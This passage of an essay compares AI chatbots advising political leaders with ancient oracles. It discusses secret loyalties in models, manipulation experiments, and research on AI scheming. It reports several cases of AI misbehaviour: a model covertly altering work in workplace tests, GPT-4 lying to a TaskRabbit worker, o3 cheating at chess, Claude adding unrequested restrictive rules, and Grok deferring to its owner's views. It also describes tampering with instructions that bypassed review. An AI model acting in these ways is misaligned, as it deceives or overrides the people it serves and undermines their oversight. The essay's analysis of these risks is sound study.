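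Somebody could also plant an aim in a model without the developer's approval. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues, discusses AI models that advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a foreign state or a company executive, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that these loyalties can be narrow or broad. A model with a narrow loyalty might recommend a certain supplier whenever a minister mentions a certain contract. A model with a broad loyalty would judge for itself, in every conversation, when and how to help that actor.

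Kwon and colleagues say that people can already train basic loyalties into models that anyone can download, and that auditors who can only question the model fail to detect them. They also mention a widely available model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is disturbing in an adviser, but it doesn't prove that anybody planted a loyalty, since the model might have picked up the habit in training without anyone intending it.

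Secret loyalties are the closest AI equivalent of Cleomenes's plot at Delphi. Someone with access to a model's training might need fewer accomplices than Cleomenes did and could influence far more conversations. But a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, and Kwon and colleagues think this gives defenders something to look for.

Users probably can't be relied on to notice an AI adviser's hidden aims. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking with an AI assistant. One group had a neutral assistant. The second group's assistant had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and the third group's had the same instructions plus a set of psychological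 tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had the hidden incentive, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. For purchases, the paper's results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, while its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. By either set of figures, the hidden incentive added more than 26 percentage points. The psychological tactics made practically no difference to these rates, so someone could misuse an assistant this way without knowing much about manipulation.

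Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden incentive mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. The researchers hadn't asked about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious. No real money was at stake, and people may be more careful when it is. The researchers gave the assistants the hidden incentive, so the experiment gives good reason to worry about planted incentives but can't show whether a model would develop one without help.

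### Aims that nobody chose

If a model acquired an aim in training that nobody intended, there would be no human beneficiary to look for. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats such aims, including what it calls "alien values", as a different problem from planted loyalties. Of the three kinds of aim, only these belong to the AI rather than to a handler.

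There are reasons to think that training could give AI models aims. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, are sceptical about much of the evidence for such aims but accept that they are possible. Developers reward behaviour that only approximates what they want, and a model may learn the approximation. Models also learn from text full of human plots and deceptions. They already set intermediate goals without being told to, such as downloading software to finish a programming task.

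Even when there is reason to expect an AI system to have an aim, showing that it has one takes separate evidence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that a system has an incentive to manipulate people if doing so would increase its reward during training. The system may not act on that incentive, for example because it never tried manipulation while it was learning. Sycophancy shows that training can produce habits nobody asked for, but a habit of pleasing each user is very different from a plan to steer a government.

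A 2026 report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes more worrying behaviour, in which AI models in simulated workplaces acted without authorization. In some tests, a model secretly altered its work instead of refusing to do it. Several other models intervened without permission but disclosed what they had done. These tests are evidence that models can act covertly against the people they work for, but it is less clear that the behaviour comes from a lasting aim.

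Users' complaints about Claude raise the same difficulty outside a simulation. Jake Kozloski, who runs Keeper.AI, said that Claude had quietly added rules to his company's software so that it ignored users' stated preferences about skin tone, and he produced logs that he said proved it. Anthropic blamed much of the behaviour users complained about on excessive caution, in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. If both are right, neither the customer nor the developer chose the rule, which makes it a small example of unintended steering. But one rule in one project isn't a stable tendency. The software developer Drew Breunig warned that asking a model why it did something proves nothing, because a model will usually apologize to a disappointed user whatever it did. Logs of a model's actions are better evidence than its later account of them.

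Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her admirers thought she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded all his own chimpanzee's interactions with its trainers and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers are making similar mistakes, and criticize the field for relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, working without a clear theory and describing results in exaggerated language.

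In one well-known example, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out computers. A researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing for the model. In another experiment, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers told them to. This shows that models can hide what they know, but they may have done so only because they were following instructions.

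Other experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task no matter what and to allow a shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert, is given information that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would call that a danger to humanity, yet the experiment would have much the same structure. They do accept some results, such as the finding that the model o3 tried to cheat at chess by rewriting the position in 74% of games.

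Their deepest objection is that a language model may have no single self to which an aim could belong, since it can take on many characters depending on what people write to it. A convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show that an actor wants to hurt anybody, or predict what he will do at home. Likewise, a model that blackmails an employee in an invented story, where it has few other ways to reach its goal, might be playing the part the story calls for.

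This is a strong objection to inferring an aim from one scenario. It also applies to the more recent tests on Anthropic's blog, which used fictional workplaces too. But the ruler may still be unsafe, because an adviser that plays a traitor can do as much damage as a real one. An aim of its own, as defined here, is a stable tendency to steer outcomes and requires no inner self. So the dispute is largely about when the harmful behaviour appears. If it appears only in stories that researchers have arranged, a ruler who asks ordinary questions has little to fear from it.

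A political crisis could resemble those stories, with conflicting orders, secret information, great pressure and a threat to whatever goal the adviser has been given. Even an adviser with no lasting aim could then behave well on nine routine questions and badly on the tenth, because the tenth prompted it to play a different role. This is speculative, and no experiment described here tests it. But even if the role-playing view is correct, it doesn't make a clean record on small questions a reliable guide to large ones.

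Better experiments would change only what the model stands to gain. For example, researchers could ask a model to advise a minister on replacing one AI system with another. In half the trials the system to be replaced would be the model itself, and in the other half an otherwise identical rival. If the model defended itself more often than it defended the rival, that would be some evidence of a preference. The researchers would still have to repeat the test in many settings, because the model's training data might just contain more praise of it than of the rival.

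### Has an AI steered a political leader?

None of these studies and reports documents an AI steering a political leader for its own ends. The closest case is the model that consulted one individual's views, but it was leaning towards a person's opinions, and Kwon and colleagues don't report that it changed any leader's decision. The persuasion experiments involved members of the public, and the reported sabotage concerned technical work.

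The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Leaders' conversations with chatbots are mostly private, and a leader who had followed bad advice might not know that anything had steered it. Suppose someone thought that there was a 10% chance of such a case having occurred, and a 20% chance that it would have become public if it had. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only to

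(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

The same arithmetic doesn't support someone who started with a high estimate for no good reason. The 10% here is invented, like the ruler's 20% chance that his adviser was hostile, and existing experiments can't replace either number with a measured one. They show how often models misbehave in situations researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour, but nobody knows how often a leader's questions create such situations.

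## Does control over access still protect anyone?

Nobody knows what most leaders ask chatbots, partly because a leader can ask alone and at any hour. People who consulted an oracle for a state could seldom do that. Governments restricted who could consult oracles or own prophetic books, so AI may seem to have removed a safeguard.

### What the restrictions did

A city that wanted a full consultation at Delphi had to choose envoys, agree on a question and wait for one of the oracle's few consultation days. Many citizens therefore knew about the consultation, and often knew the question. In Sparta, according to Herodotus, each of the two kings appointed two officials to consult Delphi. The kings kept the answers, but these four officials had to know them too.

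Roman priests guarded the Sibylline Books, a collection of prophetic verses in Greek, and could consult them only when the Senate told them to. Other prophecies still circulated privately. The biographer Suetonius reports that the emperor Augustus collected and burned more than 2,000 of them, keeping only a selection of the Sibylline Books.

The Tang Code, a seventh-century Chinese law code, banned private households from owning astronomical instruments or books on the meaning of the stars, on penalty of two years of penal servitude. People could treat an eclipse as Heaven's verdict on the emperor, so a rebel with his own astronomer was dangerous.

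These rules mainly protected governments from rivals who had their own prophecies. In Greece and Rome they also tended to make consultations public, since an assembly or senate usually had to order them. Chinese court astronomers, however, reported omens to the throne under seal.

The restrictions did much less to protect anyone from bad advice, because limiting access to an oracle didn't improve its answers. They did limit how many decisions could depend on an oracle, and the wait gave people time to reconsider. But because answers were rare, a single oracle was worth corrupting. Cleomenes had to win over only one priestess. If the Spartans had routinely compared answers from ten oracles of equal standing, he would have had to corrupt most of them.

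### Trump's questions to Grok

A ruler with a chatbot doesn't need envoys or a senate's permission to consult it. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), TIME's 1 October profile of President Donald Trump, describes an undisclosed Oval Office meeting in December 2025 between Trump and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. According to an official who was there, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy.

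He also asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

The account of the conversation comes from a single official, whom TIME didn't name. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that Grok's answer influenced the decision. The Daily Beast's headline, *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, claims more than the evidence supports. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*, a Romanian report,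 adds that nothing TIME published indicates Grok recommended the capture.

Trump's question suggests that he had a capture in mind before Grok answered. His government was already putting heavy pressure on Venezuela, including a maritime blockade, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI How Venezuelans*. Grok's answer may have made him more confident in a plan he already had, or it may have made no difference. It could have mattered a great deal if his advisers had warned him that Venezuelans would resist, but it added very little if they had told him the same thing as Grok. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know exactly what Trump asked, what his advisers had said and whether the plan changed afterwards.

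IBTimes UK reports that Venezuelans celebrated in large numbers, as Grok had predicted. But a president deciding whether to capture a foreign leader also needs to know what will happen after the celebrations, and a correct prediction about the first few days was no evidence about that. The Daily Beast points out that Venezuelans have still not had a chance to vote in free and fair elections.

### Can anyone find out what he asked?

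On 28 October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote to Trump about the report. In the letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026), they asked whether he had sought Grok's advice on his official duties. They also told him to preserve everything he and his staff had asked chatbots in the course of those duties, along with the answers.

Their legal argument relies on the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Under the act, the United States owns any document that the president or his close staff create or receive in connection with his official duties. A question typed to a chatbot fits that definition naturally, although no court has said so.

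Raskin and Garcia objected that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress before he attacked Venezuela. They also feared that unsecured chatbots could expose military plans, and that whoever controls a chatbot could use it to influence the president. They thought Musk's changes to Grok showed this second risk.

Their most instructive example comes from the military. Earlier in 2026, they wrote, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report alleged that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. An envoy returning from Delphi told people where his answer came from, but the officers preparing to stop the ship apparently didn't know that they were acting on a chatbot's answer. A record of the questions asked by the president and his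 staff would miss cases like this, because military analysts don't work for the White House.

The letter also cites reports that overreliance on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed at least 123 children. The Korea Times notes that neither the strike nor the episode involving the ship shows that Grok played a role.

A White House official replied, through the news site Nextgov, that the administration "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". But the White House also maintains that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, and someone who believed that could delete every chat and still think he had kept all the records the law required. *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that every president since 1978 had complied with the act until this year, and that a federal judge, John Bates, has ruled against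 the administration. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed the administration's lawyer hard on the limits of a president's power over his papers.

Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. As members of the minority, they couldn't compel one, and it is unclear whether they got it. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of what lawmakers say they will investigate. Its entries from 23 November to 1 December don't mention the Grok letter.

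The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, so they can issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, had noted that Raskin and Garcia would be in line to chair their committees if that happened. But a subpoena can't recover a conversation that nobody saved. In WFTV's *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized*, Raskin alleges that officials have already destroyed government records on a large scale, partly by using apps that can delete messages automatically. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security say they follow the law.

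### What Swedish and British leaders have disclosed

Some politicians have been more open. In 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a "second opinion". His example questions, quoted in PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*, were what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite.

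If this is accurate, he was using the chatbots sensibly. People who ask for a second opinion have usually already formed their own, so they can weigh the answer instead of deferring to it. Using chatbots from two companies also gave him some protection against the faults of either.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, warned that the more the Swedish prime minister relied on AI for simple things, the more likely he was to become overconfident in it. She added that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. This second objection is weaker, because they hadn't voted for his civil servants either. The public couldn't judge how serious the risk of overconfidence was, because it had only his own description of what he asked.

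The British public has seen some of the questions a minister put to an AI. In 2025 New Scientist used freedom-of-information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked for advice on policy and, as Tech.eu recounts, which podcasts he should appear on. The podcast question was a little embarrassing for him, but readers could see how much he was delegating.

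In response to a later request, the government said that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used popular chatbots for ministerial business since their appointment in September 2025. Both use AI in private, though, and Narayan uses ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. A minister who reads a chatbot's explanation of a policy problem at home can still draw on it at work.

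Trump's reported questions raise the same difficulty. His question about Maduro clearly concerned his official duties, but he could argue that some of his questions about his legacy were personal.

British ministers also depend on officials who use AI for them. Tech.eu describes a government tool called Consult, which sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. A minister could truthfully say she had never asked a chatbot about water, even if an AI summary of those responses had determined which complaints she saw.

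### What a question gives away

The priests at Delphi also learned what rulers wanted to know. But a city usually brought them one prepared question, while hours of conversation with a chatbot can reveal a ruler's doubts, the options he considered and the order in which he thought of them. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to store and search the entire conversation.

Kristersson's office said he never gave chatbots sensitive information. A critic quoted by PC Gamer replied that American technology companies would end up with small clues from which a competent analyst could work out a government's strategy.

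The critic has a point, because a question can be revealing even if it contains no secrets. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a ruler is planning to capture a neighbouring king. A ruler with such a plan has a 60% chance of asking a chatbot how the king's subjects would react, and a ruler without one has a 2% chance of asking out of curiosity. Seeing the question should raise the observer's estimate to

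(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 61%.

The numbers are invented, but this kind of knowledge is worth money. Raskin and Garcia mention an American soldier charged with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal. Anyone who could read a president's questions might make a good guess without seeing a classified document.

Musk was in the room for the meeting that TIME described, so he wouldn't have needed access to any stored conversation. Raskin and Garcia point out that he has large business interests in China, which was one of Maduro's closest allies. They offer no evidence that he told anybody what he heard.

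Access to a leader's questions would also help anyone who wanted to mislead him. One defence against a patient enemy is to hide which questions matter, but this is much harder if the enemy can read months of earlier questions and see which led to action.

Whether a company can read a government's questions depends on the contract and on how the system works. MeriTalk reports that Raskin and Garcia asked about this, including whether companies can keep what White House staff type and use it to train models. A government can largely avoid the problem by running a model on its own computers, but that doesn't help if an impatient leader uses a company's chatbot on his own phone. If nobody at his office saves the conversation, the company may have the only complete record of it.

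### Who gets the strongest adviser first

Delphi let favoured cities and individuals consult the oracle before everyone else, a privilege called *promanteia*. It was an honour, but those who went first had no reason to expect a better-informed answer than those who went later.

AI companies have begun to offer some of their strongest models to selected customers first. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon the same month. Most paying users were due to get Astra within days, but OpenAI reserved its full computer security abilities for a small group of testers.

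Early access to an informative source can give an advantage. Suppose one ruler has a new model that is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and his rival has an older one that is right on 80%. If the models' mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 26% of questions, and the new model will be right in 69% of those disagreements. A lead of a few days would rarely matter in ordinary policy, but it might during a negotiation or a military crisis. This advantage is still hypothetical. Newer models aren't always better advisers, and models from different companies probably share many mistakes.

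Staged release can also protect people from what others would do with a dangerous tool. If a model is very good at breaking into computers, keeping it from most users gives possible victims time to repair their systems. But staged release doesn't improve the model's advice for the customers who get access first, and it leaves a company to decide who may ask, as the Senate did with the Sibylline Books.

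### Records instead of scarcity

Any government would struggle greatly to make ordinary AI advice scarce again. Augustus could restrict access to prophecies by seizing scrolls, but a chatbot is available on any phone. A ban would also deprive leaders of good forecasts and the chance to compare several models.

A record of who asked what is easier to carry over from oracles to AI, because it is useful whether or not the answers are true. Four Spartan officials knew what Delphi had said, which would have made it harder for a king to invent an answer that suited him. A record would likewise stop a president from falsely claiming that an AI had endorsed his plan.

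With a record of the exact wording, an investigator could also try the reversed test on the same model to see whether it had merely been agreeing with the president. Records of oracles couldn't be used this way. The test would work only if somebody had kept access to the same version of the model and its standing instructions, because companies change both.

The Trump administration argues that keeping so many records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president. The second argument has some merit for human advisers, who have careers to protect, but a chatbot has no career. The president might still ask less candid questions if he expected historians to read them. That would be a real drawback, though a smaller one if the records stay closed for some years, and the act already allows access to some of them to be restricted.

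His successors would benefit too. John Bellinger, a legal adviser to the National Security Council under George W. Bush, told NPR that Bush's staff sometimes asked for Bill Clinton's papers to learn what he had discussed with foreign leaders. A new president would have a similar reason to find out which plans a predecessor had described to a private company's chatbot.

A record can't stop a leader from immediately following bad advice. It can make him more careful, but only if he expects someone to read it eventually, so someone he doesn't control needs a copy. Even Sparta's rule was a weak check, because the kings appointed the officials who shared access to the oracles' answers. In Washington, the president's staff decide what to save, and his lawyers are arguing in court that the papers belong to him.

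## Who decides what the answer means?

Even with a complete record of a leader's questions and the answers, people could still disagree about what the answers meant for the decision. With oracles, whoever settled that disagreement had considerable power. A group has an interpretive monopoly if it alone has the right to say what a source's answers mean. The most famous case shows that obscure oracles did not always produce such a monopoly.

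### The wooden wall

In 480 BC, as a Persian army approached, the Pythia told the Athenians to flee, and their envoys went back to ask for a better answer. In her second answer, quoted in *The History of Herodotus*, she still said that the enemy would take Attica, the land around Athens. But she promised that a wooden wall would survive, and she ended by saying that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would destroy women's sons.

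The envoys wrote this down and took it home, where the Athenians argued about it. Some older men thought the wall meant the thorn hedge that had once enclosed the Acropolis, the city's citadel. Others thought it meant the fleet. The interpreters of oracles took the last lines to mean that Athens would lose a sea battle at Salamis, and advised everyone to leave Attica and settle elsewhere. Themistocles, a newly prominent politician, replied that if Athenians were going to die there, the god would have called Salamis merciless, not divine. The Athenians preferred his advice, fought at sea and won.

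Herodotus doesn't say that the interpreters held any office, and nothing in his account obliged the Athenians to follow them. They had a reputation for expertise but no monopoly on interpretation. The obscurity of the verses still gave them influence, because they could use a few words about Salamis to argue for abandoning the country. It also gave influence to Themistocles, who was not a neutral reader, since he had earlier persuaded the Athenians to spend the silver from their mines on 200 ships.

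pomocon, in *Themistokles defeats the experts*, argues that Themistocles won partly by reading the words more carefully than the experts did, and that he could do so because Athens let citizens debate whatever their credentials. The second point is persuasive. But the choice of "divine" over "merciless" is a poor reason to risk a fleet. A better reason was that Athens had the ships, which the Athenians knew without asking Apollo. The obscure answer was useful mainly because it left them free to use what they knew. It could also be fatal, since a few Athenians trusted a wooden barricade on the Acropolis and died there.

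Herodotus wrote about 50 years after Salamis, so somebody may have changed the verses to fit the outcome. His story is better evidence of how Greeks thought a city should handle an oracle than of what the Pythia said.

People sometimes made their own decisions even when an oracle's answer was clear. The city of Argos also consulted Delphi about the Persian war, and was told fairly plainly to stay on guard at home. According to the Argives, their council understood that the oracle forbade an alliance against Persia, but offered to join one anyway in return for half the command and a 30-year peace with Sparta. The Argives had a reason to tell the story this way, because the talks failed and they stayed out of the war. Still, the story describes a council that weighed a clear answer against other reasons. In both cities, the important safeguard was that a group discussed the answer before anyone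 acted on it.

A chatbot answers the ruler directly, usually in plain, specific language. When Trump reportedly asked Grok about Venezuela, he didn't need a priest to explain the reply or an assembly to debate it. But much of the interpretation now happens before the user sees the answer. A language model's training text contains conflicting accounts of almost every political question, and its training and standing instructions affect which of them shape the answer. The Athenians had the Pythia's verses and could reject the experts' reading of them, whereas a chatbot's user sees only the finished reading unless he checks the sources himself.

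### The instructions behind an answer

xAI's 2025 changes to Grok are unusually easy to study because the company publishes many of the chatbot's instructions. PolitiFact reports that in early July, xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The first instruction is a rule of interpretation in the ordinary sense, since it concerns how to read a source.

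The New York Times tested the effect of such rules by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the successive sets of instructions xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. One was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May instructions, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Musk complained about an answer that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier and promised a fix, although several studies supported the answer. Under the 6 July instructions, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

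By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses, which did not have these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This is fairly strong evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant. A minister who asked Grok about political violence in May and again in July might have thought the evidence had changed.

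However, Musk didn't get everything he wanted from the instructions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that about a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. In early July, Grok also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed faulty instructions that had been active for 16 hours, according to KEYT. One was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the data ethics lecturer Patrick Hall said that language models don't precisely understand their instructions.

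Cleomenes got the one false answer he wanted about a rival. A developer who adds a general instruction may change many answers he never thought about, some of them conspicuously enough to expose him. But he can also target a single answer. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. Anyone who first asked the question the next day would have seen nothing odd.

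Someone other than the owner can control what a chatbot says. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply, to a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that this came from an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions. Its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), admitted that whoever made the change had circumvented the company's review process. If that is true, one person with access to a short piece of text could briefly decide what a chatbot with a great many users said about South Africa. Users couldn't have told from the answers whether the owner, the company or one employee had chosen them.

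### The person who asks

Even if nobody tampers with a chatbot's instructions, the person who phrases the question can influence the answer. South Korean politicians argued about this for several days in October 2026.

At the start of October, South Korea replaced its prosecutors' office with two new agencies, one to investigate serious crimes and the other to prosecute. On 20 October, the head of the investigating agency attended a Cabinet meeting led by President Lee Jae Myung, who had called for such officials to attend. Critics said this would damage the agency's independence, because it might have to investigate the president or his ministers. No prosecutor general attended a Cabinet meeting in the 25 years from 2000, according to Guancha's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo.

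The next day, Lee published a post on X headed "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's chatbot. HK01's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026) reproduces the text. The text cites the articles of the constitution and the Government Organization Act that put every central agency under the president's supervision, and it calls the case against attendance unconstitutional and sophistry. It doesn't include the question Lee asked.

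Opposition politicians then consulted Gemini themselves. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) collects several of the answers Gemini gave them, and Chosun Ilbo also got an answer from Gemini.

| Who asked Gemini | Reported question | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| President Lee | Whether the heads of the two agencies may attend the Cabinet | Excluding them contradicts the Government Organization Act |
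| Kim Jae-won, opposition politician | Whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality | It could make the agency look less independent |
| Yoon Sang-hyun, opposition lawmaker | Exact wording not reported | Regular attendance is inappropriate |
| Na Kyung-won, opposition lawmaker | Exact wording not reported | Presidential supervision could threaten the agencies' neutrality |
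| Chosun Ilbo | Whether it is right for the heads of investigative agencies to attend | It is uncommon, and in principle they are not among those who attend |

Na accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee hadn't published the question, so nobody could check this. But the question needn't have been biased, because the two answers mostly don't contradict each other. Lee's answer was about the law, and Kim's was about public confidence. A president can have legal authority over an agency while his regular meetings with its head make it look less independent. Each man chose which issue Gemini would appear to settle by choosing the question, and neither needed a false answer. The newspaper Hankyoreh rejected Lee's choice of issue without using AI, stating in an editorial headline that attendance was not a matter for legal argument.

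People also asked oracles questions that assumed a decision they had already made. The Athenian soldier Xenophon wanted to join a military expedition to Persia, and asked Delphi which gods he should sacrifice to for a safe return. Socrates scolded him for not asking whether he should go at all.

Lee's office denied that he was relying on AI to govern. His secretary for public relations, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee had used Gemini only to check facts about the law. Sung pointed out that Lee had made the same argument at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October, which was broadcast live. That is good evidence that the Gemini answer Lee published on 21 October hadn't given him the idea. Lee said he had cited Gemini to show how elementary his critics' mistakes were, not because he didn't know the answer, according to OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"*.

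If so, we can learn little about deference from the episode, because Lee was trying to persuade other people of an opinion he already held. But it is a good example of what Boyer calls ostensive detachment, the display that an answer has no interested author. A president who says the law gives him more power is plainly an interested party, but the same opinion looks like an outsider's when it appears under the heading "I asked Gemini".

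Some of the words attributed to that outsider were the president's own. SBS's *청와대 "이 대통령, AI 팩트 찾는 도구로 쓴 것…국정 운영 주장 왜곡* reports that an official in his office confirmed the post was not simply Gemini's answer copied whole, and said the phrase about unconstitutionality expressed Lee's own view. Pressian's *청와대 "대통령이 AI에 물어 국정운영? 사실 호도·왜곡* reports that an official gave the same reply when a journalist also asked about "sophistry". By then, several news organizations had attributed these words to Gemini. Lee, the client in this case, seems to have reworked the answer before the public saw it, whereas in the popular picture of Delphi the priests rework what the Pythia says before the client hears it.

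Publishing the exact question and the whole answer would have prevented this confusion and let critics ask again with the opposite premise. They would have had to ask several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, as the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler note in an analysis cited by The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. The same article reports that when journalists asked Trump how he used AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Lee's partial disclosure was much better, since it at least gave his opponents something to dispute.

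The argument in South Korea also shows that plain language doesn't by itself end debate. The politicians easily understood Gemini's answers and still disagreed about what to do, but they spent much of the debate quoting rival answers. One party leader reported Gemini's answer that Lee's suspended criminal trials should "of course" resume. An answer like this adds very little if anyone can get a different one by changing the question. It would have been more useful to discuss what happened the three times that police chiefs attended the Cabinet in the 25 years from 2000.

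### Reading a model's reasoning

Virginia Dignum, the professor who criticized the Swedish prime minister's use of chatbots, said that AI can't give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and only reflects its makers' views. Her remarks appear in Telegraf.news' *Премьер-министра Швеции обвинили в том, что он «поддался ИИ-психозу»*, a Russian-language summary of Swedish press reports. Much of what happened to Grok supports her view. If she were entirely right, a ruler could find out what a chatbot's makers think and correct for it, as he could with the general who always wants too many soldiers.

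Her view leaves out the possibility that a system has aims its makers didn't choose. The ruler then couldn't work out which way to correct from the makers' opinions, and the makers might be as badly misled as he was, so somebody would have to study the system itself.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 displays some of its reasoning, which showed that it had searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long comparison of the arguments on both sides.

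Willison found no instruction for Grok to follow Musk, which would have been the obvious explanation. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. A few days later, xAI gave a similar explanation and added an instruction that Grok's answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company also said that the habit was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

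If xAI's account is true, Grok reflected its owner's views even though nobody had told it to. In that case, Dignum's description fits Grok's answers but not their cause. The cause matters because a company can withdraw an instruction at once, whereas a habit acquired in training may survive an instruction to stop. Grok is probably also the model that Kwon and colleagues mentioned in their paper on secret loyalties. The evidence for a planted loyalty looks weak here, since anyone who expanded Grok's reasoning could see its searches.

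Like the interpreters in Athens, Willison read a puzzling text and explained what lay behind it, but he had better evidence. Anyone who paid for a subscription could repeat his test, and when AFP asked Grok 4 about colonizing Mars, it also saw the program turn to Musk's posts. The searches also showed what the program had done. Grok's stated reasons for them are less trustworthy. Its explanation that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence" is generated text like the answer itself, and may not describe what caused the search. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

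Published instructions have gaps as well. Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was missing from the instruction history the company had made public.

Other specialists examine the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. They look for patterns that accompany a particular concept, such as deception, and can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the answers change. This is usually better evidence than the model's own explanation, because it tests whether the pattern affects the answers. But the specialists choose the pattern's label, and a pattern that accompanied lies in their examples might accompany fiction or sarcasm elsewhere.

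A minister would therefore have to treat their findings as uncertain evidence. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has an aim its makers didn't choose. A test detects 80% of such models, but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it flags this model, the chance rises to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

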